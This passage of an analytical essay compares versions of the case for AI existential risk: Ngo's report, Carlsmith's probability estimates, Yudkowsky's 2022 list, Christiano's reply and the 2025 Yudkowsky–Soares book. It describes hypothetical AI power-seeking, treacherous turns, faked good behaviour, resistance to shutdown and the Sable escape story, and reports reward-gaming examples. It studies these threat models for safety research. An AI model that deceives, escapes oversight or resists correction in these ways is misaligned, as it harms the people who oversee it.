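In his premise about superintelligence, Ngo defined intelligence by what a system can do, separately from what it is motivated to do. This definition includes the orthogonality thesis, or at least the part of it that the argument needs. He gave Good's intelligence explosion less prominence than it used to have. He expected AIs to surpass people through interactions among many AIs, because developers can copy them easily, the copies can learn from one another as people learn from their culture, and they can improve their own training. Good described only the last of these processes.

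### What it takes to have a goal

Omohundro's prediction that self-improving machines will end up maximising expected utility had offered a shortcut to the conclusion that advanced AI will have goals. Ngo rejected the shortcut on the grounds that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one tells us nothing about what it will do. (A robot that twitches at random maximises the function that gives full marks to exactly those twitches.)

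Ngo looked at two alternatives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Ngo objected that this works only if we already have some idea of the system's likely goals, which we don't for a network with a trillion parameters. The researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo thought this was a promising start, but wondered what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents.

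His own account lists six abilities that make a system more goal-directed. Such a system is aware of itself as part of the world, makes plans, judges them by their consequences, considers consequences that are far away or far in the future, works as a coherent whole towards its goal, and adapts when circumstances change. All six come in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic judges its options by their consequences to a limited extent. An AI with a high degree of all six would be the AGI of the older literature, and could see why power would be useful to it. But Ngo noted that even a highly agentic AI might never seek influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

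Ngo argued that AGI would be agentic only if training selected for agency, and that high intelligence alone would not produce it. The human visual system does very sophisticated processing without pursuing goals, and a language model might likewise learn to answer questions that no human can answer without having goals of its own. He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If it holds here, an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than an AI with desires.

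But there are also pressures towards agency. In an open-ended environment, an agent that considers the long-term effects of its actions will generally do better than one that doesn't, so training will favour it, especially when it has rivals. Companies will also want agents, because an AI that is trying to help its users understand the world is more useful than one that only answers accurately.

Ngo's reply to a comment shows how far he had moved from the older case. A reader raised two classic examples, the paperclip maximiser and an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, and asked whether Ngo thought the argument behind them was invalid. Ngo said he did, because "it skips over the most important part", which is what it means to give an AI a goal.

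Suppose developers reward an AI each time it solves a mathematics problem, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means possible, or the narrower goal of solving them by thinking. Ngo did not know which to expect, but thought the narrower goal was more natural for a task like this. People often have narrow goals like this. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be a little surer that at least one arrives, but this normally doesn't occur to them.

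### From training to misaligned goals

Despite this, Ngo argued that AI could still be dangerous because of how its goals might generalise. Evolution never selected people for caring about what happens in a thousand years or on the other side of the planet, yet some people spend their lives on such things. Similarly, an AI always rewarded in training for collecting resources in a small simulation might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible, and keep that goal in a much larger world. Developers will also encourage this kind of generalisation deliberately, because they can't train an AI to be a chief executive by running it through thousands of complete careers.

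Ngo listed among his more novel claims the idea that an objective function is best seen as a tool for shaping an agent's motivations, not as a specification of what its makers want. On this view, even a perfect objective function could leave the agent wanting something else. That is likely because people can't always recognise good behaviour, what they want is complex and nuanced, and the data rarely distinguish the intended goal from others that would have produced the same behaviour. Seeking influence may also be useful on many training tasks, so an agent could learn to value it for its own sake. Ngo thought the likelihood of this depended on whether such subgoals arise during training and how complex they are compared with the developers' intended goal.

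"Five theses" relied almost entirely on the complexity of human values for this step. Here it is one reason among several, and the others could make an AI misaligned even if human values were simple.

According to Ngo, whether misaligned AIs would then take control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, what constraints people put on them, and how well humans cooperate. He left out misuse. He also left out Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario, in which people lose their influence gradually, and wrote that he placed little credence in such arguments until somebody had explored them more thoroughly. If Christiano's version is the baseline, Ngo therefore dropped part of the argument.

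Ngo argued for a fairly modest conclusion. He borrowed Russell's analogy of a message from space saying that aliens will land in the next century, which people should prepare for seriously even if they doubt the message and have no idea whether the aliens are hostile. But he warned against stretching this to say that AI safety would still be a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. If the chance were that low, he thought there would probably be some confusion in the basic concepts to sort out first.

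Ngo discussed the report in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, along with his recent conversations with Yudkowsky about how difficult alignment is. That year he also began a new version of the argument, starting from the premise about misaligned goals. He wrote that earlier presentations, including his own, had mostly framed this premise in terms of abstract principles, and that he would now describe how such goals might emerge during training.

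When Ngo and his co-authors published the paper at a machine learning conference in 2024, they criticized earlier work more sharply than before. They included Ngo's own 2020 report among writings that discussed deep learning "very informally" and engaged little with the technical literature, the same complaint he had made about other authors in 2020. In the new account, an AI learns enough about its own situation to exploit flaws in its reward, acquires misaligned goals that apply more and more broadly, and seeks power once people deploy it.

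### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wrote that, of the existing overall analyses, Ngo's was probably the most similar to his own. Unlike Ngo, he set a deadline of 2070 and assigned a probability to every step. He chose the date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

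- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over humans.

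Carlsmith called these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it isn't strategically aware. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it does so to further some objective. Carlsmith deliberately didn't require superintelligence, or even AI that can do everything a human can. An APS system also doesn't have to maximise a utility function.

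| Premise, each assuming those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.21 |
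| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.14 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.054 |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.051 |

Multiplied out:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Carlsmith used "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, they have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table to burn. Companies might likewise build strategic planners because they want them, or because the available training methods happen to produce them. He gave the most weight to the usefulness of planners. His main doubt was whether the tasks people care about require planning, since predictions that AI will need the same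 abilities humans use for a task have a poor record.

Most of the older material ended up in the premise about difficulty. Carlsmith counted behaviour as misaligned if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives rather than its competence. He then narrowed the worry to misaligned power-seeking. For example, an AI that runs an electrical grid and supplies only one of two towns in certain storms is misaligned and could do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity as long as it does not try to acquire more computing power or stop the engineers from switching it off.

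Instrumental convergence connects ordinary misalignment to power-seeking. Carlsmith restated it as a claim about APS systems whose planning serves problematic objectives, and he treated it as empirical and possibly false. Training could conceivably produce a system that never considers plans for gaining power. But such a system would have to understand perfectly well how power would help it and consistently ignore this when it planned, which struck him as "a delicate dance".

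Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker have objected that intelligent people are often not power-hungry. Carlsmith replied that this depends a good deal on how hard power is to get. For example, most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few try to start a billion-dollar company.

An AI may develop problematic objectives because developers reward something that only correlates with what they want. In one experiment, an AI that earned reward for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect measure of success, an AI could learn the wrong objective, because training searches for systems that perform well and does not directly control their objectives. In an example Carlsmith borrowed from Hubinger, an AI is trained to reach the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks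 the exit in every training maze, the AI may learn to look for green arrows instead.

Carlsmith went no higher than 40% because his premise concerns only the inputs that systems actually receive after deployment. He expected it to be very difficult to build a useful APS system that would not seek power on any physically possible input, but he was much less sure that it would be so difficult for the inputs received after deployment. He thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that testing would reveal many problems, and that developers could limit what a system is able to do.

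Carlsmith put the chance that humanity fails to contain the problem at only 40%, even after a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina). Before that much damage was done, he expected "warning shots", in which weaker systems try to lie, escape or grab resources and get caught. He thought these would be of limited help. Punishing an AI for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems can also better predict which behaviour humans are looking for, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it plays a smaller part in the argument. It helps explain how people might fail to react in time, but they could also fail for other reasons. Carlsmith gave the example of climate change, which was still unsolved when he wrote, decades after scientists agreed it was a problem.

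Carlsmith used the orthogonality thesis mainly at the very end, to argue against the hope that AIs would use the future well after taking it from us because all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right values. An AI that aims to lose at chess will not discover, as it becomes more intelligent, that it ought to try to win. He worried that people might lose power without choosing to, but he did not claim that they should always keep it, and thought that sharing it with AI systems might eventually be right.

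### How much weight can the 5% bear?

Carlsmith did not put much trust in his probability estimate. When he used low-end and high-end values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. He also had two broader doubts. The scenario seemed to him a very specific vision of the future, and such visions are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who were already worried.

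Rohin Shah filled in his own numbers for the same argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, as he reported in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research in the field. The estimates are so unstable that this practically agrees with Carlsmith's figure. But both divided up the problem in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show whether that way is right.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new figures for the individual premises, but arithmetic limits what could have changed. The total had to roughly double, and since no probability can exceed 100%, raising any one of the 65%, 80% or 95% figures alone would not have been enough. If a single premise accounts for the whole change, it was either the difficulty of alignment or the failure to contain the damage, and its probability rose from 40% to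 at least 78%. Several smaller increases could also have doubled the total. Without a breakdown, critics can't tell which of the six premises to argue about, which loses much of the benefit of separating them.

### Soares's objection to multiplying

Soares commented on an earlier version at Open Philanthropy's request and later published his notes as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned, and agreed with its conclusion, but objected to how Carlsmith broke down the risk. Carlsmith treated catastrophe as requiring many things to go wrong, while Soares found it more natural to think that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that any one failure could be enough to cause catastrophe.

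Invented numbers show the difference this makes. If catastrophe requires three things to happen, each with a probability of 0.7, the risk is $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$, but if survival requires three such things, the risk is $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$. Another reviewer similarly complained that Carlsmith asks how we might avoid a catastrophe when he should ask how we could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 could still face one in 2071.

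Carlsmith knew about such problems, which Yudkowsky had called the "multiple stage fallacy", and listed three in his report. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may underestimate the later ones. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the total falls as premises are added. Someone who never goes above 0.9 can reach 0.73 with three premises but only 0.53 with six. The third problem is that the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepted this last point, described his total as a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

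He also had a reply. An argument with few premises may simply hide the number of things that have to happen, and some outcomes really do require many. To check whether the number of steps was distorting his answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%:

$$0.65 \times 0.35 \times 0.20 \approx 0.05.$$

The check is weaker than it looks, as Carlsmith admitted, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He also restated both versions in positive terms, as a list of reasons why things might turn out fine, and put the chance of that at about 95%. This doesn't answer Soares's objection, because Soares wanted a list of statements that must all be true for humanity to be safe. In Carlsmith's positive versions any one true statement is enough, so they have the same structure as the originals with each premise negated.

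Both ways of dividing up the problem are valid in probability theory, and a perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from both. For everybody else, the choice matters because Carlsmith's list leads readers to look for an explanation of how disaster could come about, while Soares's leads them to look for an explanation of how anyone would prevent it. Seeing both lists from one person would be more informative than seeing either defended as the correct one.

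### Matching the premises

| Premise in *Superintelligence* | Ngo | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can go with almost any goal | kept, in the definition of intelligence | kept, mainly to support the last premise |
| Advanced AI will act as an agent with goals | narrowed to AI whose training selects for agency | narrowed to cases where usefulness or training methods favour it |
| Most goals give an AI reasons to seek power | narrowed to agents with large-scale goals | narrowed to strategic planners with problematic objectives |
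| Human values are hard to capture | kept as one reason among several | made optional |
| AI improves very quickly | made optional | made optional |
| One AI gains a decisive lead | made optional | made optional |

Ngo and Carlsmith also added an assumption that people will respond. Ngo made the outcome depend partly on constraints and cooperation, and Carlsmith gave human correction its own premise. Carlsmith also added a separate premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, or at least made an old assumption explicit.

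Ngo and Carlsmith disagree about which step of the argument is weakest. Ngo was least confident that superintelligent AI would be an agent with large-scale goals, but fairly confident that such agents would take over if they were misaligned. Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives to build strategic planners at 80%, and was much more doubtful about a takeover. Their definitions explain part of the disagreement. Ngo's AIs are much more intelligent than humans, whereas Carlsmith's APS systems only have to outperform the best humans at some important tasks, so people have a better chance of stopping them. A critic who showed that future AI will be a collection of tools without goals would therefore undermine the step Ngo trusted least, but one that Carlsmith considered fairly secure.

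Carlsmith's conclusion is also much weaker than the one in "Five theses", where Yudkowsky held that an AI with a grab-bag of nice-sounding goals will end badly. The 2070 deadline accounts for only part of the difference. Suppose that APS systems are feasible, that the incentives are strong, and that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones. Carlsmith's remaining premises still give a risk of only

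$$0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.25.$$

On these numbers, people avoid catastrophe three times out of four even when alignment is hard. Carlsmith also has a different catastrophe in mind, permanent disempowerment, and extinction is just one way it could happen. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an indifferent machine would kill people to use their atoms, but Carlsmith wrote that an AI need not want their atoms for anything. In his version, AIs have reason to harm people who compete with them or get in their way.

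Both reports do more than refine the argument of *Superintelligence*. Ngo rejected the inference that an AI given a goal will pursue it without limit, and replaced it with a theory about training. Carlsmith dropped the requirement that an AI share our values, which Bostrom had said in a 2015 talk that he saw no way to avoid. Both reports look much more like refinements when compared with Christiano's work, which already dealt with ordinary machine learning and many competing systems.

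Ngo and Carlsmith announced most of what they changed, which counts heavily against a charge of implicit rewriting. Ngo said that his report had come to express his own view. Carlsmith listed his departures from the literature near the start of his report. He put less emphasis on rapid progress, self-improvement and a single dominant actor, focused on power-seeking, and did not rely on utility maximisation. In his 2022 talk *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he presented his argument as the basic case "as I see it". Both also gave the rise of machine learning as a reason for the changes, and Ngo accepted that many of his arguments would therefore lose their relevance if the field moved on from machine learning.

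Readers did not always keep these qualifications in mind. One wrote under the last part of Ngo's report that it felt like "the full explanation of AI risk that I would have written". Under Carlsmith's forum announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a commenter welcomed a new examination of what the core argument "is (or should be)", treating two separate questions as one.

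Carlsmith came closest to a claim about the past in a footnote, where he acknowledged that several people, including Ngo in 2019, thought the arguments for AI risk had shifted or drifted. He saw some of this in places, but wrote that "for me at least", and for various others he knew, the basic thrust had been pretty constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might have default incentives to disempower humans. He added that he did not regard a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to it. This is hard to dispute as a report of what he and his acquaintances believed. Carlsmith did not quite offer it as a description of the argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had put before the public, which would need a lot more evidence.

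The thrust of the case looks more constant when it is stated briefly. In a later essay, Carlsmith called the "second species" argument the most succinct case for AI risk. He reduced it to one premise, the arrival of a more powerful species, and the conclusion that this is scary. He said it was very far from airtight, and he had already identified problems with it in 2021. For instance, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas AI developers have some say in what they build. Carlsmith still often uses this version when he has only two sentences, and none of the changes in the table would affect it.

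## What did Yudkowsky's 2022 list and the 2025 book keep, drop and add?

Ngo and Carlsmith restated an argument that other people had made famous. Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed much of that argument himself, so it is fairest to compare his later texts with his own earlier writing. "Five theses, two lemmas" (2013) is the most useful piece for this comparison because it names the premises one by one.

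### A badly organised list

In the preamble to MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he had failed several times to produce a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone. He said that readers have different reasons for thinking people would survive, and that some get upset if he doesn't answer theirs first. He gave up and published a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

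In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky assumed that readers already knew what orthogonality and instrumental convergence were and why they were true. He wrote that anyone who didn't needed a different introduction. The list therefore relies on two of the five theses of 2013 without arguing for them.

The 2022 list has 43 numbered items in three groups. In the first nine, Yudkowsky argued that people have to solve the problem for very powerful systems and within a limited time. The next 27 are his reasons for thinking current methods won't work. The last seven are complaints about the field of AI safety, which he considered mostly unproductive.

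Three preliminary points come before all this, and one of them greatly lowers the target for alignment. Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and would count alignment as solved if anybody at all survived. He was not asking for AI that shares human values exactly, or for proof that it is safe. In 2013 he had argued that getting human values almost right would still lose most of what people care about. By 2022 he would have counted an AI that got them badly wrong as a success if it left some people alive, but he still thought developers were not on course to build one.

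Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared this to neural networks, where for decades most researchers used a complicated mathematical function that worked poorly in large networks, and then found that a very simple one, $\max(x, 0)$, worked much better. He expected alignment to have similarly simple solutions, but he didn't expect anyone to find them in time.

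### Why the first failure would be the last

Yudkowsky wrote that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn from failures, but if an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. Developers can experiment freely on weaker systems. The critical try is the first time they run a system that could, for example, get onto the internet and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients for microscopic machines. In the story he usually tells, the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that sends back proteins, and persuades a person who doesn't know what the proteins are for to mix them.

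He also argued that people can't just decide not to build such a system, because computer chips are everywhere, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. In his view, the first careful developer therefore needs to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that run most modern AI. He said he did not advocate this and had chosen it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He argued that any AI powerful enough for such an act would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

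An earlier version of the idea appears in "Five theses", where one strategic implication was that a careful project would need some advantage over less careful competitors. The 2022 list made this a much more specific requirement, and a good deal of the list's pessimism depends on it. If nobody has to do anything drastic with the first powerful AI, developers can keep their systems weaker for longer and test them more.

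### Why training might not carry over

Developers can't teach an AI not to kill people by letting it try and then penalising it. They have to train it where it can't do serious harm and hope that it still behaves well once it could. Researchers call this change in conditions a distributional shift. The smiley-face machine in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter failed in this way, but in his 2022 list he added that some problems may not exist until the shift happens. An AI with a real chance to overthrow its makers faces that choice for the first time, and a laboratory simulation of it may teach the AI very little.

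He tried to estimate how many problems would appear late. At some point an AI may become able to fake good behaviour. If nobody knows where this comes in the order of $N$ alignment problems, then on average

$$\frac{N-1}{2}$$

of the others first appear after it, which for 21 problems is ten. From then on, a treacherous turn is possible. The estimate assumes complete ignorance about the order, though, and Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could try to bring the later problems about early. He doubted that they could foresee all the important ones.

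Even with unlimited safe practice, training an AI to achieve an outcome does not necessarily give it the goal of achieving that outcome. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people don't pursue this as a goal, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. He argued that the same mismatch between training target and goal would arise in AI even if the target were exact and very simple.

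This is a large departure from "Five theses" in 2013, where AI goals go wrong because human values need a long description and developers would supply a short one. In the evolutionary argument, the target is about as simple as a target can be, and the result still goes wrong. Ngo had called this the target loading problem in 2019, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues had analysed it as "inner alignment", but it was new for one of Yudkowsky's numbered statements of the case to make it central.

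Yudkowsky argued that an AI's abilities would survive the shift to new situations even if its goals didn't, because reality "hits back" against false beliefs. An AI with a wrong picture of the world makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. But if its goal matches the intended one throughout training and differs only in other situations, training has nothing to correct. He concluded that once abilities begin to generalise far, they will generalise further than alignment does. The asymmetry seems real, but it doesn't show how far the learned goal will be from the intended one. Developers can also choose new training situations to tell the two goals apart, which evolution never did.

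Complexity of value remains in a smaller role, in an item about two ways of making AI safe. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, then let it act unsupervised. Yudkowsky thought this was out of reach on a first try because human values are too complicated to teach, let alone program by hand. The other is to build a corrigible AI, one that allows people to correct it or switch it off. This requires less knowledge of human values but conflicts with instrumental convergence, since an AI can rarely achieve its goal once it is switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky's first lemma in 2013 had recommended something close to the first approach, which he now thought was even less workable than the second.

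### Looking inside

Yudkowsky doubted that researchers could catch a dangerous AI by inspecting it, because nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". Even if they found a plot in a medium-strength system, he argued, they still wouldn't know how to build a strong system without one, and a competitor might build the strong system anyway. Using a detector of bad thoughts in training would partly reduce those thoughts and partly make them harder to detect.

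Checking what the AI proposes would not be enough either, because a plan that people can fully understand in advance is unlikely to be much better than what they could do themselves. Yudkowsky compared this to showing people in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They couldn't tell why cold air would come out, because they didn't know the physics.

These difficulties are partly independent, but the claim that detection wouldn't save anyone depends heavily on the earlier claim about competitors. If governments were prepared to stop every developer once someone found a plot, finding one would be extremely valuable.

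### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose version of the case was based on ordinary machine learning, replied later in June 2022 with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning beforehand that persuades everybody. He accepted that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He also thought that many alignment projects were not working on the key difficulties.

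Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky conflated two claims. Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right the first time it really matters, but rejected the claim that they can't learn much about it beforehand. He argued that researchers can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and find out which methods fix them, as they would in other areas of research. He thought they could also study faked good behaviour deliberately before it became dangerous. He believed that the lack of a forced, visible failure makes it much harder for institutions to act, but has less effect on the science.

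He thought the search for a pivotal act was misguided. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and doing the profitable things that a dangerous AI would otherwise have used to grow. He also expected AI to transform research, or take over by more ordinary means, well before any system could kill everyone with nanotechnology.

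Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident that people couldn't check an AI's proposals, because in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than coming up with one. He considered animal breeding a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He expected that humans carefully bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would show both traits across the range of current human behaviour, although the breeding might fail far beyond it.

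The breeding comparison is hard for Yudkowsky to dismiss, because evolution is his only example of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence. But the experiment is imagined, and it provides little evidence about minds far more capable than ours, the kind that worried Yudkowsky. Overall, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky raised good considerations but then asserted conclusions much stronger than his arguments supported.

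One commenter on the list explained the lack of interest in pivotal acts in similar terms, saying that many researchers expect plenty of early misalignment and smaller disasters before any AI can destroy the world, and so concentrate on supervising the earlier systems. Another suggested that people who agree on how fast AI will improve have little left to disagree about. That can't be entirely right, since Christiano's points about checking and breeding would still matter if progress were fast.

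### The missing basics

Yudkowsky had told beginners to look elsewhere for an introduction. In April 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered one in ten points. He had been citing Yudkowsky's list to explain why he was so worried, but wrote that it was relatively long and emphasised specific technical problems over "the basics".

Bensinger replaced the word "AGI", which people were beginning to apply to existing chatbots, with AI that can do science and engineering at a human level. He expected such AI to outperform people almost at once, because human brains did not evolve for science and can barely multiply two long numbers. He also restated instrumental convergence without mentioning agents or their desires. He argued that most plans that would succeed at a very hard task, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed, include gathering resources and removing possible threats,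 since these steps make success more likely. He expected that carrying out a plan picked at random from all those that would succeed would very probably kill everyone.

On this account, the danger comes from difficult tasks themselves, so the argument doesn't need an AI that is self-aware or has humanlike wishes. Its weakest point is the next step, where Bensinger claimed that current machine learning produces something more like a random plan than like the plans of brilliant people. He needed that claim because nobody picks plans at random. He pointed out that an AI trained to imitate people needn't resemble them, just as a weather model needn't be a cloud. That shows an imitator could be alien, but not that it would choose among plans without regard for the people it learned from.

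Bensinger also made two points absent from "Five theses". He said that such AI was probably not 50 years away and could well be 5 or 15, and he complained that neither the field nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously. He called the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless".

### The argument of the book

Unlike the 2022 list, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025, is an organised introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares begin by separating hard predictions from easy ones. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or who will build it, but they think it is easy to predict what would happen afterwards.

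In the first chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it towards a chosen outcome. They argue that humans are the most general thinkers on Earth, but that nothing in physics makes the human brain a limit. In the second chapter, they explain that companies make a modern AI with a training process that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs improve. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers do, so developers "grow" AI rather than design it, and they can no more read its thoughts from the numbers than read a person's thoughts from their DNA.

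The third chapter is about how such a system comes to want things. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" loosely, as when people say that a chess program wants to win. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to persist, because persistent systems succeed more often. One of their examples is a computer security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve hidden text from a server. The server had accidentally not been started, and o1 found a way to start it so that it would output the text directly.

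Here the 2025 book argues that capable AI will be an agent with goals, the claim Ngo had found least certain. In the o1 episode, a system persisted at the task people had given it, which is weaker than having a long-term goal of its own. The chapters that follow depend on the stronger claim.

The central step, in the fourth chapter, is the evolutionary argument from the list. Training rewards one thing and produces other preferences that happened to go with it at the time, just as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. The authors conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Some critics objected that an argument about the results of existing training methods should rest on experiments with existing models, and that the authors had given few.

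In the fifth chapter Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't think people would be useful to an AI with strange preferences. It could build better workers and trading partners, and if it wanted company, it could design something that suited it more than we do. It would also have reasons not to leave people alone, since they might build a rival. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the subjects of the sixth chapter, which deals with how an AI confined to computers could win a fight. It could earn money and pay people to act for it, for example, and it might discover technologies nobody else has thought of.

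The middle of the book is a single story, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers. Its many copies cooperate and try numerous schemes at once, so no single scheme has to succeed. People lose control before Sable improves itself into a true superintelligence, and the Earth is eventually used up. The authors deliberately made many things hard for Sable, but a sympathetic reviewer noticed three assumptions that help it: the copies share one aim, no comparable AI opposes them, and nobody organises an effective response.

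The tenth and eleventh chapters return to the first critical try. Yudkowsky and Soares think aligning superintelligence combines the difficulties of three other engineering problems. A space probe has to work after launch, when nobody can reach it to make repairs. A nuclear reactor has fast reactions and narrow safety margins, and a computer system has to withstand attackers who search for a weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the AI companies' plans resemble alchemy. They reject OpenAI's former plan to have AI do the alignment research, arguing that an AI good enough to solve the problem would already be dangerous.

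### What they want people to do

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They propose an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. It would concentrate the necessary chips in places that several powers could monitor. They suggest that nobody should own more than, say, eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. They prefer a low limit because nobody knows how many GPUs would be enough to cause a disaster. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI techniques.

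If a country outside the treaty began building a prohibited data centre, the treaty's members would first ask it to stop and invite it to join on equal terms. If it refused, they would have to destroy the data centre by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional airstrikes, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation.

In 2022 Yudkowsky said that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, and that agreements among the major powers would only buy time. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The book's treaty is meant to bring about that halt, with chip controls covering the hardware and a ban on publishing covering the software. The book's plan doesn't need a pivotal act by a friendly AI, because governments would impose the halt.

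The book's technical argument is much the same as the list's, but its remedy is different. Yudkowsky had made the change public in March 2023, when he called for a worldwide shutdown in *Time* magazine. The final chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", is more hopeful than anything in the list, and in it the authors remind readers that humanity has avoided nuclear war. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, shared their worry about the race to build superintelligence but was less optimistic that people could delay it everywhere.

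### The supplement and *The Problem*

The book is short for the number of objections it has to meet, and Yudkowsky and Soares printed codes at the end of each chapter that link to further material online. In *Resources for Introduction*, they write that they intended the book to stand on its own and to contain "the entire core argument", but some of the older case is easier to find in the online material.

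Orthogonality is the clearest example. The book makes the point without using the word, by observing that a car can go to a supermarket or a hospital however good the driver is. The supplementary page *Orthogonality* names the thesis and argues for it with the example of a person who is very good at producing tiny titanium cubes but does it only to feed a family. It argues that the calculations this person uses to work out how to make more cubes could directly control what some other mind does. That mind could pass an ethics exam, because it would understand what people consider good, and still go on making cubes.

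Yudkowsky and Soares add that we can't infer from orthogonality which goals are easy to give an AI. For that, they refer readers back to chapter 4, where they argue that the goals that training instils most easily are complex, weird and unintended. That argument would fill a gap in "Five theses", where Yudkowsky reasoned about randomly generated goals.

MIRI published a second introduction, *The problem* (2025), on its website in February and on LessWrong in August. MIRI staff wrote it independently of the book, but it makes nearly the same case in five points: AI won't stop at the human level, it will pursue goals, the goals will probably be wrong, wrong goals would be lethal, and governments can still prevent this.

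MIRI gave a more direct reason than the book's for expecting an AI to have goals. To complete a long task, an AI has to notice unexpected obstacles, make new plans and keep going, and this is nearly all that MIRI meant by pursuing a goal. Someone who tries to switch it off is then another obstacle. Omohundro made the same argument with a chess robot, where MIRI used the chess program Stockfish. The argument is plausible for an AI with one long task, but a company might also train an AI to stop whenever an authorised person asks, and still find it useful. MIRI would reply that this obedience can't be relied on to last as the AI becomes more capable, but that is a claim about training and needs separate support.

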